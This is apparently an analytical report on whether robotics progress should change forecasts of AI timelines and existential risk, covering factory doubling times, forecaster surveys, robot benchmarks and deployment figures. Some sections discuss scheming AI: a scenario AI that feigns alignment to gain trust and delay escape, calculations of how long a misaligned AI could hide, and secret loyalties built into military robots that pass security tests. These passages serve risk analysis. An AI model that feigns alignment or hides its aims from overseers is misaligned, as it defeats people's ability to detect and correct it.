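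The six-month figure for humanoids is measured, but it is the least useful guide to the future because doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from a few million. However, neither of the one-year estimates is based on an example of an economy that ran without people. The AI Futures Project relies on comparisons, such as with a car factory that produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and with plants and insects that reproduce in weeks.

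A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised a related objection, asking why anyone should treat biology as an upper limit when nobody expects the cheetah to set the top speed of machines. The reader is right that evolution needn't have found the fastest possible design. But although the fruit fly shows that rapid copying is physically possible, it doesn't show how many decades of engineering it would take to match.

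### What might slow the growth

Binder's calculation describes an economy that is already automated. Getting there takes longer because the machine tools needed to make the first robots are scarce. In his model of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Denain and Rivière looked more closely at the first few years. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million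 humanoids by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would take unusually good luck.

The factories in *AI 2027* make 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, near the top of that range and two years early. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scenario's total includes robots of every shape and its factories are run by superintelligence, while Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and mostly set aside robots that build robots. Still, it suggests that the scenario's first year is its least believable. Shortages of gears and factories would delay the start by a few years but would do little to stop the later doubling.

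Raw materials seem to be a weaker objection. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow its growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

Regulation could matter more. Binder expects it to slow deployment but thinks a permanent ban would fail, because allowing robots would make a country vastly richer within a few years and some country would give in to the temptation. This argument is persuasive about small states acting alone, but less so about a deal between the US and China, because the two could pressure everyone else and a robot industry big enough to matter would be hard to hide.

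Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and he thinks someone will probably have automated the rest by then. His argument depends on people freed from other jobs being able to learn the remaining ones, which is doubtful if those jobs require years of experience in a particular chip factory.

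Robots are better evidence about AI's growth than about its self-sufficiency. If they could do nineteen of twenty essential tasks, AI would still depend on people for the twentieth. Its physical power could therefore grow enormously while it still had a reason to keep people alive. The number of robots is useful evidence about the risk of war or domination, but for the risk of extinction it matters more whether any essential job still needs a person.

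Binder and Lee disagree most sharply about whether intelligence is enough. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot under intelligent control, but much weaker evidence that the machines will last. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of nonstop work. If it broke down after one week, as Lee fears, it would have done about $5,000 worth of work, so any repair costing more than that would make it a loss.

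### Robots and the power to refuse

People could lose power to other people who own the robots. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and Binder thinks this need has kept rulers accountable. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and often do. If machines did all the work, any state could resemble a petrostate. It could also outproduce its rivals even with a small population. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

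In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Leaders who replaced these people with AI loyal only to themselves would no longer need anyone's support. Those in charge of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into its systems, for example into military robots that pass their security tests.

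A coup of this kind requires much less capable robots than self-sufficiency does. Armed drones and patrol robots could make soldiers' consent unnecessary long before any machine could do an electrician's job. The new ruler would still be vulnerable to a general strike until robots could do the strikers' work, though armed machines might frighten people back to work before then.

People could lose influence without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's labor and participation. As competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI one job at a time, they need people less, and people's influence shrinks. Software can replace people in many office jobs, but people would keep some leverage through physical jobs for as long as robots did them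 badly.

None of these arguments depends on AI having aims of its own, so aligning AI with its owner's wishes wouldn't answer them. But they should have only a modest effect on a forecast of existential catastrophe as FRI defines it, though they matter much more under Toby Ord's broader definition.

### Does slow robotics buy time?

If AI becomes dangerous well before robots are good, people may still have years to correct mistakes. They could study, retrain or switch off a system that had behaved badly, and it could not kill them and carry on without them. *AI 2040* recommends limiting robot production along with AI progress, which would deliberately extend this period.

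The same delay gives a misaligned AI a reason to behave well. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it appears aligned. A later system waits unusually long before attacking, to be sure of winning. Every week without treachery makes people trust it more, and most conclude that the alignment problem is solved.

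How much an AI's good behavior should reassure people depends on how likely a misaligned AI would have been to reveal itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that an aligned one would never cause trouble. If a misaligned AI had a 50% chance of revealing itself each year, two years without trouble should lower the estimate to about 10%. If it understood that it still needed people, and so had only a 5% chance of revealing itself each year, the same two years should lower the estimate only to about 28%.

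Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may discover its aims or replace it. If the chance of either happening were 10% each year, the AI would have about a 73% chance of lasting three years but only a 21% chance of lasting 15. If it were 1% each year, the AI would have an 86% chance of lasting 15 years. Slow progress in robotics therefore helps much more when people can examine an AI's aims directly, or test it in situations it can't distinguish from real opportunities, than when they can only watch how it behaves.

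An AI that expected its developers to catch it might act early, while it still needed people. It might then fail, or destroy itself along with its victims. The attempt could kill a great many people, but while robots were still limited, it would be less likely to result in an AI that could keep operating without the surviving humans.

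## The view that robotics progress is a sign of general AI progress

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe without robots may still treat a capable robot as a warning, as the concerned group in the FRI study probably did with the model car. Companies use similar methods to build robots and to build AI systems that might hack, deceive or design weapons, so a surprising success with robots is some evidence about those systems.

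The most telling successes would involve unfamiliar objects and places. A robot that folds the same shirts on the same table mostly shows that its makers recorded enough examples of that job. If a robot can clear the table in a house it has never seen, with dishes unlike any in its training recordings, it is probably applying what it learned elsewhere, perhaps even from the images and text its model was first trained on. Someone who had expected AI to need new data for every job would then have reason to think that general methods transfer widely, and so that highly capable AI is nearer than they had thought.

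### How strong a sign

The strength of such evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. To update, a forecaster converts their current probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance that AI able to do nearly any desk job will arrive within ten years. If such AI is coming that soon, she thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 a robot will be able to tidy homes it has never seen. If it isn't, she puts the chance at 20%. The likelihood ratio for success is 60/20, or 3. Her odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7, so a success would raise her estimate from 30% to about 56%. The ratio for failure is 40/80, or one half, so a failure would lower her estimate to about 18%.

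Now suppose the robot only has to tidy one house, where it has trained for months. Nadia might give it a 90% chance of success if highly capable AI is near and an 80% chance if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.125, so success would raise her estimate to just under 33%, even though both robots might look equally impressive in a video.

Bad hardware weakens the evidence from failure much more than the evidence from success. If Nadia learned that robot hands were worse than she had thought, she might halve her first two probabilities, to 30% and 10%. The ratio for success would still be 3, so success would raise her estimate to 56% as before. But failure would now lower it only to 25%, because a robot with poor hands might well fail even with good software.

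### Two questions on Metaculus

One of the best-known public forecasts of general AI includes a robotics requirement. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a system to assemble a model car. A companion question about the first "weakly general" AI system has no such requirement. In late July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032 for the general system and August 2028 for the weakly general one, with nearly two thousand forecasters on each question.

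The two questions differ in more than robotics, so the gap of about four years between their forecasts is not a reliable estimate of how long robots will take to catch up with software. The stronger question's Turing test, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies from Metaculus, lasts two hours and lets judges send images and audio files as well as text. The stronger question also demands expert knowledge and programming skill. The weaker one has an easier Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Both require a "single unified software system", a phrase that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces from the weaker question, so an excellent chatbot and an excellent robot controller from different companies would not count together. Someone could therefore expect robots to manage the car in 2029 and still give a date in the 2030s.

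The forecasts are also very uncertain. In October 2025, Metaculus gave a median of June 2033 for the general system, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. That range is nearly 17 years wide, about four times the gap between the two forecasts.

The median has barely moved since. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032, a shift of eight or nine months during a period when AI software improved enormously. Perhaps many forecasters never updated their answers. Or forecasters may now expect the model car requirement to be met last, so news about software would hardly affect the date. The question would then be a forecast about robots, and people who quote it as a forecast of when AI will match human thinking would be misreading it.

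### Every task and every job

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of each at 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first three rounds, and Portfolio reports the fourth.

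| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This gap is odd because a job is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it. They suggest one possibility is that respondents pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. If that were right, the gap would roughly measure how far researchers expect robots to trail other AI.

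Other answers in the same surveys count against this explanation. In 2023, before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care came third, followed by management and the arts. If respondents had been thinking mainly about robots' lack of dexterity, they should have named trades such as plumbing and electrical work.

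The first survey shows the same pattern. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents who had studied in North America gave median estimates of about 11 years until machines could replace truck drivers, 41 for surgeons and 124 for AI researchers. The eight-decade gap between surgeons and AI researchers seems more likely to reflect how remote full automation feels when people think about particular jobs, especially their own, than a considered forecast. Grace and colleagues also mention this possibility, and add that some respondents may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

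Small changes in wording greatly affect the answers in these surveys. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by given years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Others gave the years by which they expected the probability to reach given levels, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. Expertise in robotics seems to affect the answers less. Toby Walsh asked almost the same question about human-level AI in a 2017 survey, and the median answer was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts.

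AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the figure for tasks far more widely than the figure for occupations, and combines the two into a single estimate. This is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event. But someone who thinks physical work explains the gap between the two figures should keep them separate, because a combined estimate would hide that gap.

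### A definition without physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves robots out of its definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

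FRI's definition without robots produced a date about 18 years later than the Metaculus question, which includes a robot. But FRI also asked different people, set a high bar in every desk job and required a majority of the panel to agree. These differences outweigh whatever the robot adds, so subtracting one date from the other can't show how long physical skill will take. A cleaner test would ask the same people about two definitions that differ only in whether they include physical work.

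The definition also determines how a robotics milestone should affect the forecast. If a robot built the model car tomorrow, it would meet one of the Metaculus question's requirements, so the forecast date should probably move earlier even if the feat were no evidence of broader AI progress. Under FRI's definition, the same feat could affect the forecast only as evidence of progress elsewhere.

### Laundry and Lego

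AI Impacts has also asked about particular robotics tasks, including folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and assembling any Lego set from the pieces and instructions using non-specialized hardware. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from the 2016 survey, with 17 respondents on each task. The median respondent gave laundry folding a 50% chance within five years and an 80% chance within ten. For Lego assembly, the figures were 30% and 60%.

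The 2016 forecast's five-year date passed in 2021, when no robot was known to fold laundry like a shop employee. In the 2023 survey, researchers still put laundry among the tasks with at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible in the next ten years. The 2016 forecast therefore looks somewhat early, though an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

The ten-year date passed in the middle of 2026, and nobody seems to have scored these forecasts systematically, which would be hard to do. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a lab might have met the condition without building the robot. The laundry robot has to fold as fast and as well as a person, and a video of one neatly folded shirt doesn't reliably show either. Success with a few Lego sets is weak evidence about all of them.

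Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing this fairly well by 2023. They seem to have underestimated progress on at least one kind of writing and overestimated progress on laundry. This is what we would expect from Moravec's paradox, but the comparison covers only two tasks, and the samples were tiny.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 still didn't expect physical tasks to be the last ones AI could do. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, later than most of the 39 tasks in the survey. But they expected it to take 22 years to routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems and 27 to solve a famous unsolved problem.

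### What happened between 2023 and 2026

Someone who judged AI by progress in robotics during these years would have badly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

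One of the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey questions shows the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, the institute asked forecasters to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time was an hour and a half, and the median forecasts were between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached three hours and six minutes.

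By November some forecasters expected much faster progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speedup. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define such a researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. North American respondents to the 2016 survey had expected that automating AI research would take more than a century.

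The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% and distinguishes automating AI research from doing all digital tasks. Neither milestone requires a robot, and robots seem to play little part in how these forecasters set their dates. To predict when AI will automate coding, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) considers the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue.

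Cotra and Lee agreed that humanoid robots were still not very useful, but disagreed about why. The lack of capable robots therefore turned out to be little evidence about AI's progress on desk work. Most forecasters should now expect to learn less from the next robotics result than they would have in 2023, because they can look at the software directly.

Suppose direct tests of software have raised Nadia's estimate of the chance that highly capable AI is near from 30% to 70%. She has also learned that robots can lag far behind software, so she now gives the tidying robot a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 if highly capable AI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her estimate would fall only to about 69% if the robot didn't arrive by then, and rise to about 74% if it did.

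A long delay in robotics could still become informative. If AI surpassed the best human researchers in 2027, companies would presumably use it to improve robots. If robots still performed very poorly in unfamiliar homes five years later, despite plenty of money and decent hardware, that would be a reason to doubt either that the AI was as capable as it seemed or that research ability transfers to physical problems.

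### What text benchmarks might miss

A good reply to all this is that physical work tests abilities that written tests can miss. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and similar questions may have appeared in the training data. In a stranger's kitchen, a robot has to work out which facts matter, predict what its own movements will do, and notice when a glass is slipping. An early mistake changes the problem it faces next. AI that does very well in exams might be bad at all of this, and if so, it might also be bad at running a factory or recovering from a plan that has gone wrong.

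This is a reason not to rely entirely on written tests, but a weaker reason to rely on robots, because software tasks can test some of the same abilities. The AI Impacts surveys include playing an unfamiliar computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world by spending time in it. Tests like these require AI to learn from the results of its own actions, and a faulty motor can't be the cause of a failure. Early mistakes also cause problems later in long software projects.

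Software can't easily imitate touch, friction and the untidiness of real objects. Robotics progress deserves little extra weight as evidence of general AI progress if handling these is a small, specialized part of intelligence, but much more if human reasoning grew out of dealing with the physical world and AI without this experience will always have gaps. Rapid progress in software since 2023 seems to favor the first view, though it can't rule out gaps that nobody has tested for yet.

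Robots can also succeed in a new place without much transfer. If a company recorded people tidying 100,000 homes, its robot might cope with the next home just because that home resembled several of the recorded ones. To judge whether a success shows transfer, forecasters need to know how different the new place was from the training data, and companies have little incentive to be frank about this.

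### Sooner or more dangerous

Evidence that highly capable AI will arrive sooner is not automatically evidence that it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that Nadia, back at her original 30%, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if highly capable AI arrives within ten years and at 6% if it doesn't, because a later arrival would leave more time to learn how to control it. Her overall estimate is

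0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 6% = 7.2%

If the robot succeeds, her probability of early arrival rises from 30% to 56%, but her estimate of the risk rises by only about one percentage point, to about 8.3%. If she thought AI would be equally dangerous whenever it came, her estimate wouldn't change at all.

How much a milestone should change a risk estimate also depends on the deadline. If Nadia thought the risk by 2040 was 5% with an early arrival and 0.5% without one, the same robot would raise her overall estimate from about 1.9% to 3.0%. So after a robotics milestone, a forecaster can reasonably be much more worried about the next 15 years but hardly more worried about the century.

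This could explain some of the modest answers in the FRI study. Yael's rise from 17.5% to 21% if the robot built the car corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 for catastrophe. That small update is compatible with a large change in when Yael expected powerful AI. Most of the skeptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues already expected powerful AI by 2100, so a robot would give them even less reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe, unless they thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived earlier.

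A forecaster may also believe that AI will need people until robots can replace them. To this forecaster, a robot that copes with unfamiliar homes suggests both that AI in general is advancing faster and that a hostile AI would have to keep people alive for less time.

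## What robots can do and how many are in use

At the end of 2026, robots could fold laundry and tidy bedrooms in homes they had never seen, though slowly and with many mistakes. No robot was known to have assembled the model car from the FRI study. Factories had about five million industrial robots, most of which repeated movements that engineers had programmed. Perhaps the most surprising progress came from general language models, which could control robot arms without any training on robots.

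### From camera images to movement

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. For a simple arm, a VLA can output each movement as just seven numbers. Six set the position and tilt of the gripper, and the seventh opens or closes it.

π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, has two main parts. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, these are a language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and an "action expert" with 860 million, which generates the movements. Both are small. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VIA*, note that VLAs are often orders of magnitude smaller than the leading general models, partly because there is so little robot data to train them on, and that this hurts their planning and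 physical reasoning.

Large models are also slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests at the AI company Anthropic, found that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the language models could manage one every few seconds. Many companies therefore use a language model to plan and a VLA to carry out each step. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Butter-Bench* that even the planners are often small. They take the humanoid company Figure's use of a planner with seven billion parameters as a sign that movement, rather than planning, was holding back demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher.

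Recordings of robots at work are scarce, but developers are collecting them quickly. For a model called LingBot-VLA, the company Robbyant used about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot, according to *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026). Six months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported more than 100,000 hours, which is about 17 years of a person's waking life at 16 hours a day. Robots still have trouble with tasks that most 17-year-olds can do easily, such as tying a shoelace, so either the recordings leave out something important or robots learn much less from each hour than people do.

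Physical Intelligence also trains on recordings of people and of robots working by themselves. It found that simply merging these sources gave poor results, but the mixture worked much better when the prompts included more varied context. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes other approaches. Skild AI trains on simulations of many robot bodies, and 1X derives movements from a model that generates video.

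General training doesn't yet produce a robot that can start a new job without further training. Before testing LingBot-VLA on 100 tasks on each of four kinds of robot, Robbyant trained it on 130 extra recordings per task, or 13,000 for each kind of robot. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, it invited them to upload their own data and train the models further. If every workplace has to do this extra training, robots will spread much more slowly than software.

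### What the best robots do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence task by task, looking at success rates, speed, and performance with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. The table gives some of the best results they found.

| Task | Success | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | The site is arranged around the robot |
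| Folding towels for businesses (Dyna Robotics) | 99% of over 200,000 towels accepted | Not given | Simple, uniform items |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95% claimed, over one hour | About four times slower | No test with new types of parcel |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Five to ten times slower, or worse | Shirts must already be buttoned |
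| "Robot Olympics" tasks such as turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% on average | About five times slower with the key | No test with new locks |

Robots succeed less often as the objects and surroundings become less predictable. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as varied as books and bags of sweets, but it works in an area without people and calls for a person when it gets stuck. Rivière and Denain think slowness matters less than unreliability, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and its owner can do something else while it folds the laundry.

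Most of these figures come from the companies that make the robots, and some need checking. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, supposedly at about 60% of human speed. That is roughly one napkin every 100 seconds, so the speed comparison makes sense only if the fold was elaborate. The run is still impressive, because a day without human help is much better evidence of reliability than a two-minute video.

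The best evidence that robots can cope with unfamiliar homes also comes from Physical Intelligence. It trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, and the model then put away clothes and made beds in new ones, performing nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. It often failed on the first try. On a generous reading, this is the robot that Nadia was waiting for in the previous section, but it falls short if the owner must be able to go out and come back to a tidy room.

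π0.7 went further by folding T-shirts with a type of robot arm on which it had no laundry data. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills* reports its developers' claim that it did about as well as people with hundreds of hours' experience of steering robots. This is good evidence that skills transfer between robot bodies. It is weaker evidence that robots can pick up new skills, because the company's models had already folded plenty of laundry on other robots.

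Google DeepMind's results are similar. Its robots have laced shoes, taking about four times as long as a person, and plugged cables into the front panel of a computer. In November 2026 Google announced a faster robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists among its sources.

### Remote control and staged demonstrations

Videos often make robots look more capable than they are. Tesla has shown its humanoid, Optimus, lifting the lid of an outdoor bin in a Tesla training warehouse and dropping in a bag of trash, but the robot didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, close the bag or carry it anywhere. 1X has shown its $20,000 humanoid watering plants, apparently under remote control. A G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, running another firm's software, spilled water on the floor and poured some on the leaves when it watered plants.

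Companies can hide a robot's failures by publishing only its best take. If a robot succeeds one time in five and its makers film ten attempts, they have an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Rivière and Denain give Figure credit for publishing an uncut hour-long video of parcel sorting, because most companies publish short, edited clips, sometimes sped up tenfold.

Some robots work alone until something goes wrong. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots ran eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that a person had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. Customers may accept this, but companies rarely publish how often someone had to step in.

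A remote-controlled demonstration can still show that a robot's motors and grippers are good enough for a job, even if its software isn't. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether software or hardware is holding back humanoid robots, and such demonstrations are useful evidence on that question as long as the company discloses the remote control.

### General language models as robot controllers

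Several groups have used general language models to control robots without training them for it. In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, used a small wheeled robot to test how well language models could plan an errand. The robot had no arms, so the test didn't depend on fine movement. The tasks included working out which package held butter, finding a person who had moved, and waiting for that person to pick up the butter.

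Sharrock and colleagues tested how well six models could control a robot, giving each model five attempts at each of six tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding 40% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37%. Each model made only 30 attempts, so the top two differed by one success. Google's specialized model for physical reasoning scored 27%, below its general model. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. No model passed the task that required noticing that the person had moved and asking where they were. During testing, a robot approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge.

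All six models date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic measured some of this improvement by repeating its August 2025 experiment, *Project Fetch* (2025). In the original experiment, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

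In a second *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only had to plug in a laptop, type the first prompt and approve commands. The model took about nine and a half minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. But those tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the robot's camera and laser sensor. Like the human teams, the model failed to program the robot to bring the ball back. It got the robot behind the ball, but the robot then knocked the ball without enough control.

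How well an AI model operates a robot depends heavily on the controls it is given. Berman and colleagues asked models to move a simulated arm directly, in tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the best model completed only 5.5% of them. On ten of these tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to identify an object and get its distance. Models did much better when they could supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), but worse than the VLA alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, supervision by the strongest models helped.

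The researchers paused the simulation while models computed their next action, which made the tests easier than real life. Even so, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. No model could guide a real four-legged robot through a full lap of the office corridors, and one made the robot charge at a glass door because it saw the target's reflection.

Hu and colleagues at Stanford got far better results by having a model move a virtual gripper on the screen and check from the image that it was in the right place before moving the arm. They tried three OpenAI models on six simulated tasks, ten times each, including opening a drawer, fitting a nut onto a peg and arranging seven blocks by color. The success rates were 38%, 73% and 100%, with stronger models doing better. The strongest model's 60 successes in a row are remarkable, but a robot that failed one time in 20 would still have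 about a 5% chance of achieving them. The system also completed tasks with a real wheeled robot.

Harder tests bring the scores back down. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tried ten models on 182 manipulation tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 47.8%. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), it completed 32% of 25 relatively easy simulated jobs. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) tested models on simulated tasks such as pouring, stacking blocks and folding clothes. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the OpenAI models in the Stanford study, took part in all of these tests, with very different results:

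| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Success |
|---|---|
| Six tabletop tasks with a virtual gripper, Hu and colleagues | 100% |
| Pouring, stacking and similar tasks with better tools, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* | 52.0% |
| Pouring, stacking and similar tasks with another set of controls, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* | 34.4% |
| 182 varied manipulation tasks, Huang and colleagues | 41.8% |
| Tasks with humanoids, *Gym-Anything for Robotics* | 0% |

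No single number can therefore measure how well language models control robots. The best comparison with specialist models is in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, which tested them in a simulator. The top model trained specifically for robots averaged 58.1%, only about six points more than GPT-6 Astra, a general model without robot training, scored with the better tools. There was nothing to compare for humanoids, where the only success was in football, when a robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 kicked the ball while falling over.

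The models usually fail at the physical part of the task. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of planning tasks, nearly twice its score for manipulation. Models often finished the early steps and then dropped the object, put it in the wrong place or stopped too soon. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examined individual actions across 12 sets of manipulation tests and found that the agents recognized objects reliably and could recover from some mistakes, but had trouble grasping things and lining them up.

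### Has any robot built the model car?

There is no good evidence that any system has met the model-car milestone or done anything equivalent. The closest task in Rivière and Denain's review is assembling a piece of IKEA furniture that the robot hasn't trained on, and they place it in the lowest of their five stages of development. The nearest attempt they found was at the University of California, Berkeley, where a robot positioned the planks of a simple shelf and a person put in all the screws. The robot could handle only one kind of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

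Their review dates from February 2026, and the language models described above have improved since. But fitting a nut onto a peg in a simulator is still much easier than building a detailed car out of small parts. The evidence suggests that following the instructions would now be easier than handling the parts. Leading models can read a manual and plan a long series of steps, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence reported a form of memory that lets its robots do tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

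The rest depends on reliability. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't correct mistakes, it will finish the car about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it notices and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand will ruin the car, and it will finish about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). Getting better at correcting mistakes could therefore bring the milestone much closer even if robots' hands didn't improve.

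The milestone is easier to reach because the question requires only one success. A robot that finished the car 13% of the time would have about a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Robots could therefore reach the milestone while still much too unreliable for factory work, and a forecaster would be wrong to take it as a sign that they were ready.

### How many robots there are and what they do

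The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, that the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025 to a record five million, more than twice the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so some 190,000 older robots must have gone out of use. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

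China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that about 96,000 of them went to makers of electrical goods and electronics, and 79,000 each to the car industry and to metal and machinery firms. Robots in such factories typically weld, place components or move parts between fixed positions. Rivière and Denain exclude most industrial robots from their review because those robots follow a script or a human operator.

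The count of five million is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI could take over. An arm that welds the same joint thousands of times a day can't go and repair a water pump. The count does show how many motors, gears and technicians the industry can already supply, which would matter if the software suddenly improved.

There are far fewer humanoids than industrial robots. Even at the six-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière measured, 300 humanoids a year would grow to only about 19,000 a year after three years, a small fraction of the number of industrial robots that factories install. Many buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so a humanoid that has been sold may not be doing useful work. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 and Figure's humanoid about $130,000.

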